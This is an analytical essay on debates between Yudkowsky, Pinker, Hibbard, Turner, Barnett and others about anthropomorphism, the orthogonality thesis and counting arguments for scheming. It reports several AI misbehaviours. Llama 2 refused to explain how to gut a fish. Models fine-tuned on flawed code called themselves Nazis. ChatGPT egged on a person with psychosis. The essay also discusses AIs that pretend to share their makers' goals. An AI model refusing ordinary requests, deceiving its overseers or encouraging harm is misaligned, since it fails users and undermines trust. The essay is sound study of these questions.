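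Maciej Cegłowski makes a cruder version of the point in *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk on his site Idle Words. He says the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who mostly lay around playing video games. The roommate is human, so he is poor evidence about machines, but he does show that great ability can go with small ambitions. A robot that only wants to fetch one cup of coffee has no obvious use for the solar system once it has done so. Yudkowsky's side can answer that the robot might keep using resources to become more certain that the coffee had arrived. That answer assumes a machine that will use any amount of resources for a tiny increase in probability, and it's not clear why every capable AI would do that.

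### Capability again

Several of the best-known replies to Pinker concern how capable an AI could become rather than anthropomorphism. Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, attacked *Enlightenment Now* in Salon in 2019, partly for listing Russell among the experts who aren't worried. Pinker answered in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Pinker wrote that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard, and he accused Russell of imagining an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announcing that it needs them.

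Aaronson replied in 2022 that superintelligence must be possible, since a computer could in principle simulate Einstein at a thousand times his natural speed. Pinker answered that Einstein's genius did not extend to many fields, and that fast thinkers would still have to wait for slow experiments. In a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers and called it "a projection of our own unconstrained imagination". Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a single device that plays music, keeps a calendar and orders food.

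Pinker's position on this question has weakened. In 2022 he expected "better and better gadgets", each good at its own job, and doubted that larger language models would stop making silly mistakes. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), points out that the models did improve, and that those best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in these skills.

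In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky says anthropomorphism leads people to treat the village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, when the two would be almost indistinguishable on a scale that included all minds. Pinker denies that there is such a scale. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, that IQ measures differences among humans and can't be extrapolated upward to a machine that deduces everything. So each thinks the other side is judging machines by a human standard, but neither objection establishes what a machine would want.

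The economist Bryan Caplan assessed Yudkowsky's argument step by step in 2016. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and accepted instrumental convergence, but he disagreed with the third step, that AIs could plausibly gain capability very fast or pull very far ahead of people. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a weak reason to worry, since no person or species is automatically nice either. Yudkowsky needs the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously nasty, and Caplan found that plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. His doubt about this premise has held up better than his doubt about capability. The two later made a bet in which Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front and gets back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by 2030.

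### Extinction by default

In 2008 Yudkowsky objected to people who announce what AIs in general will do. Yet the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sounds like just such an announcement. So does Soares's statement to Yascha Mounk, a political scientist and podcast host, that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that literally everybody dies.

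The book's claim covers only a superintelligence built with something like present techniques and understanding, and it allows that a kind superintelligence could exist. Soares also says "most likely", which a few friendly minds in mind design space wouldn't refute. The forecast doesn't require anyone to know what the AI will want, because Yudkowsky thinks a great many different motives would lead to the same outcome.

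But that is a claim about what most of those motives have in common, and it needs its own support. An engineer who learns that her colleagues have no theory of bridges can say that she wouldn't drive a truck over theirs. To say that the bridge will almost certainly fall, she would also need to know, for instance, that most ways of piling up steel won't hold 30 tons. Yudkowsky and Soares think they know the equivalent about possible minds. If they are wrong, ignorance of an AI's motives is still a good reason to be afraid of building one, but it doesn't make extinction the default outcome. Alexander shares much of their worry and, Pinker reports, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

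## Whether AI trained on human writing still counts as an alien mind

Yudkowsky's main claim about minds in the 2008 chapter is that a great many kinds are possible. Living things resemble one another partly because evolution rarely replaces a part once other parts depend on it. Many of the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body also lay out ours, and the machinery that makes the cell's fuel is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. An AI inherits none of these shared parts. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in the draft that any two AI designs might be less alike than you and a petunia. He therefore rules out anthropomorphism altogether instead of just advising caution.

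The size of the space of possible minds is a poor guide to which minds people will build. Almost all possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet a page pulled at random from a library shelf will probably make sense, because a person wrote it. AI developers train language models on an enormous quantity of human writing rather than picking minds at random, and that method could plausibly keep producing minds near the small region that Yudkowsky assigns to humans.

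A critic made a similar objection online in 2010, long before ChatGPT. The critic argued that an AI would have to understand human language to become very intelligent, and that most possible designs would lack the many humanlike abilities needed to think in language. The critic also argued that humanlike AI would be easier to build and more useful, so predictions of it would tend to come true. That was a good guess about how the field would develop. But the critic said that a mind could think like a human without having human emotions or a primate's interest in status, which leaves open what such an AI would want.

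### Counting possible minds

The orthogonality thesis has weaker and stronger versions, and in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) criticizes people who worry about AI for switching between them. The weakest, which Cooper considers trivially easy to defend, concerns only what is possible and implies that an AI won't necessarily be friendly. A stronger version adds that there is a substantial chance it will be unfriendly. According to the strongest, intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, and a friendly AI is extremely unlikely.

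The width of mind design space supports the weakest version, that clever and unkind minds are possible. It supports the strongest version only if training an AI is something like drawing a mind at random. Even Yudkowsky's 2008 conclusion that forecasts about AIs in general have no support needs more than the weakest version, because clever and unkind minds could be possible but rare.

It is also hard to define a random draw. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an online essay, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox starts with an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle's edge. If someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the edge, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

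- If you pick its two endpoints at random, 1/3.
- If you pick a random radius, and then a random point on it as the chord's midpoint, 1/2.
- If you pick the midpoint at random from the whole disc, 1/4.

Each method is reasonable, and the question has no answer until somebody chooses one. The same goes for asking what a random superintelligence would want.

A commenter objected that friendly minds would be a tiny fraction of those produced by almost any method, unless somebody put a lot of very specific information into it. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would also produce legs. Most would produce blobs of brain, yet natural selection produces clever animals with legs all the time. The author didn't claim that training would produce kindness as reliably, and said nobody really knows how hard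 that would be.

Counting the functions a neural network could learn has already failed to predict which one it learns. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the argument that AIs will probably scheme, meaning pretend to share their makers' goals while pursuing others, because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honesty. The AI researcher Alex Turner quotes their main example in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Neural networks can learn to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999 from a set of worked examples, even though nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to other sums. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible totals, so a function chosen at random from those that fit would get each new sum right about once in 20,000 tries.

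Turner concludes that counting arguments give roughly zero evidence of scheming. I think this is slightly too strong, since a count can still show how much the training has to accomplish, and being good may not be a simple rule like addition. Turner also limits his claim to AIs that nobody has trained to pursue goals. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on tasks that reward results, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea.

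### Hibbard and the smiling faces

In June 2006 Yudkowsky argued by email with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, about whether a machine that learns from human examples will learn what its teachers intended. In a 2001 article Hibbard had proposed giving machines "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when humans were happy and punished when they were unhappy.

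Yudkowsky quoted this in his draft as an example of technical failure, next to a story he admitted might be apocryphal. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. He used the superintelligence that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces as his example of the same failure in a network trained on smiles.

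Hibbard (2006) objected in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*. He had never proposed using the kind of network the army used, and he thought that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build something that recognized human expressions better than people do. He had also given up hard-wiring, and in a 2004 paper had suggested instead that the machine should keep learning what happiness looks like, with people's agreement as its reward.

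Yudkowsky replied the next day that a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, would still have learned to recognize the weather. There is no separate AI to check the code for mistakes, because the AI is the code. He said he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal.

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was relying on primitive systems that fail for trivial reasons. In his next email, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them. Any computer can tell a smiley from a human face because the pixels differ, but nothing in either picture determines whether both count as smiles. If the training examples are three human smiles marked as good and some dogs, cats and boats marked as bad, "human smiles" and "anything smile-shaped" both fit. He accused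 Hibbard of the mind projection fallacy for treating the classification Hibbard wanted as a property of the picture.

In his 2008 post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the ways to divide images into smiles and everything else. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them. No realistic set of examples could narrow those down to one. This resembles the counting arguments that Turner attacks, but Yudkowsky concludes more carefully that the rule a machine learns depends on which rules its learning method favours, and that a builder who doesn't understand the method can't assume it favours the intended one.

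In his third email, Hibbard argued that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it more reward, is a way of stating a problem, not an algorithm. He counted evolution and the scientific method as examples. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), his public response, he accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one kind of neural network. He also argued in the email that people mostly agree about what counts as a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to classify things as they do. He thought it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to run the galaxy but unable to recognize a face.

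Hibbard was right about reinforcement learning, but Yudkowsky's problem still applies, because it affects any method that learns from a limited set of examples. Hibbard also reasoned that if reinforcement learning makes both humans and machines intelligent, machines will classify things roughly as humans do. But he also counts natural selection as reinforcement learning, and the biologists in Yudkowsky's chapter went wrong by expecting natural selection to follow human standards. His point about rewarding agreement is better, because it keeps giving the machine information about what people mean.

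Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, because a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Six years after the emails, Hibbard (2012) admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the AI he had proposed would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He presented this error as different from the smiley-face objection, which he still rejected and now called moot, but it is quite close to Yudkowsky's example of permanent smiles.

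### Whether language models vindicate either man

Language models have learned human categories far better than *Magical Categories* would suggest. In that post, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of creating a chess player by showing a neural network examples of won and lost games. Today's best chess programs do include neural networks that evaluate positions directly, though the programs play much worse without searching ahead.

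Matthew Barnett argues against Yudkowsky in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He grants that Yudkowsky always expected a superintelligence to understand human values and always thought it would be hard to make one care about them. But Barnett says Yudkowsky and his colleagues also expected difficulty in getting a usable statement of those values from a machine before it became dangerous. People can now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and Barnett thinks its answers are nearly as reliable as an average person's, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

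Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it prefers. He said the central role of language models slightly raised his estimate of the chance of success, but the rise of deep learning greatly lowered it, because nobody can see how deep learning systems work inside.

I think Barnett is right about the history. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", and that no training data could fully mark out a category like "good". His point seems to be about more than getting an AI to care. But Barnett's conclusion gives Hibbard's side only limited support. One commenter noted that you could also get human-level moral judgments by phoning a random number and asking whoever answers. Another replied that a language model inside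 the AI would have the AI's own information and could keep up with it, unlike the stranger. That is an advantage, but somebody would still have to make the AI act on the model's judgments.

The categories a model learns can also include things that people would leave out. When asked for the best way to gut a fish, Meta's Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds. Its learned idea of harm fitted its training well enough but also covered something hardly anyone would object to. This is the problem Yudkowsky describes on a small scale, although this mistake was harmless and easy to spot.

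### Bad code and Nazis

If language models pick up human categories from human writing, they might pick up human character too. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues further trained language models to write flawed code. The models then called themselves Nazis and behaved badly in other ways unrelated to code.

The models seem to have learned something like "be bad", since flawed code and Nazism have little in common except that people disapprove of both. People understandably read this as humanlike, but you wouldn't predict it by putting yourself in the model's place. A programmer whose boss asks for sloppy code doesn't usually come to admire Hitler. The models behaved more like stock villains, who are bad in many ways at once and are common in the stories and arguments used to train such systems.

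Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow training is broad but uneven, and depends partly on what the model was like beforehand. They could predict how badly a model would answer a question after the training from its internal activity as it read that question before the training, even if it had not yet been trained as an assistant. They also varied the training schedule, but didn't find a good way for a model to learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere. What a model absorbs from text therefore seems to affect how it goes wrong, but Zhang and colleagues made their predictions by measuring the model rather than by imagining themselves in its place.

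Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the 2025 result on another of their book's web pages, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They call it a minor piece of good news, because if bad behaviours come as a bundle, good ones may too, and developers might get many of them by training for one. But they doubt that what the model has learned as "good" is actually good, since it may, for example, put too much weight on social consensus. They also doubt that having the concept means acting on it. They compare a model's personas to masks, and think the important question is what drives the machinery that picks the mask. Their example is ChatGPT, which says that nobody should egg on a person with psychosis and then does so itself.

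The mask comparison explains why people can use empathy to predict a chatbot's behavior so well for a while. Recognizing the character it is playing helps them guess its next line, but is much less help in guessing when the character will change. However, the "machinery" behind the mask is also a metaphor, and the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot has a single set of underlying drives with its own aims.

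Turner warns that researchers' vocabulary makes it easy to imagine such aims. In reinforcement learning, developers call the training signal a "reward", so people ask whether an AI will try to maximize it, the way a person would seek more of something rewarding. According to Turner, in the most useful modern methods the signal just controls how strongly each example changes the network. He says the confusion misdirected thousands of hours of his own research. An AI could still come to pursue its training signal, but calling the signal a "reward" is not evidence that it will.

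### Neither a person nor a lawnmower

Yudkowsky and Soares now warn against mechanomorphism as well as anthropomorphism. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they reject the story in which an AI wipes out humanity by carrying on with its task like a runaway lawnmower, unaware that people wanted something else, since a very capable AI would know what they wanted. They think *The Matrix* makes both mistakes, because its machines are cold and unfeeling and therefore disgusted by human emotion.

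Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of mechanomorphism is Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989, as world chess champion, that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue offered him a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and the next year he lost a match to it. Deep Blue found the move by searching through an enormous number of positions, without any love of chess or wish to prove itself. They conclude that a machine can produce humanlike results without anything like a human's reasons.

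The Deep Blue example fits language models less well. Deep Blue's move looked human because good moves look the same whoever finds them, whereas a language model sounds human because its developers trained it to reproduce what humans write. Its humanlike answers are therefore better evidence of something humanlike inside, but they aren't proof, since one can learn to predict what people will say without wanting what they want, as con men do.

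Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that understands what people want, is indifferent to it, and does strange things nobody asked for. Someone who imagines the AI as a human expects resentment or affection instead, and someone who imagines it as a lawnmower expects it to misunderstand. If an AI correctly says what it should do and then does something else, that is evidence against the lawnmower comparison but not the human one, because people often do the same.

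A better test is whether the good behaviours stay together as models become more capable and meet new situations. If models have absorbed something like human character, one that is honest and considerate in familiar settings should mostly remain so. Yudkowsky and Soares expect models to keep some of these traits without the others. Researchers could check this from one generation of models to the next, but the two men say that today's good behaviour matters little for superintelligence, so it is hard to know what result short of a superintelligence would change their minds. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that they offer no theory that data could refute. This criticism seems too strong for what they predict, but fair for when they expect it to happen.

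*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety will depend largely on whether an AI reliably refuses to go rogue when it has the chance, and that its motives for refusing need not be especially humanlike. If so, Yudkowsky could be right that a language model is an alien mind and still be wrong that it is likely to kill us.
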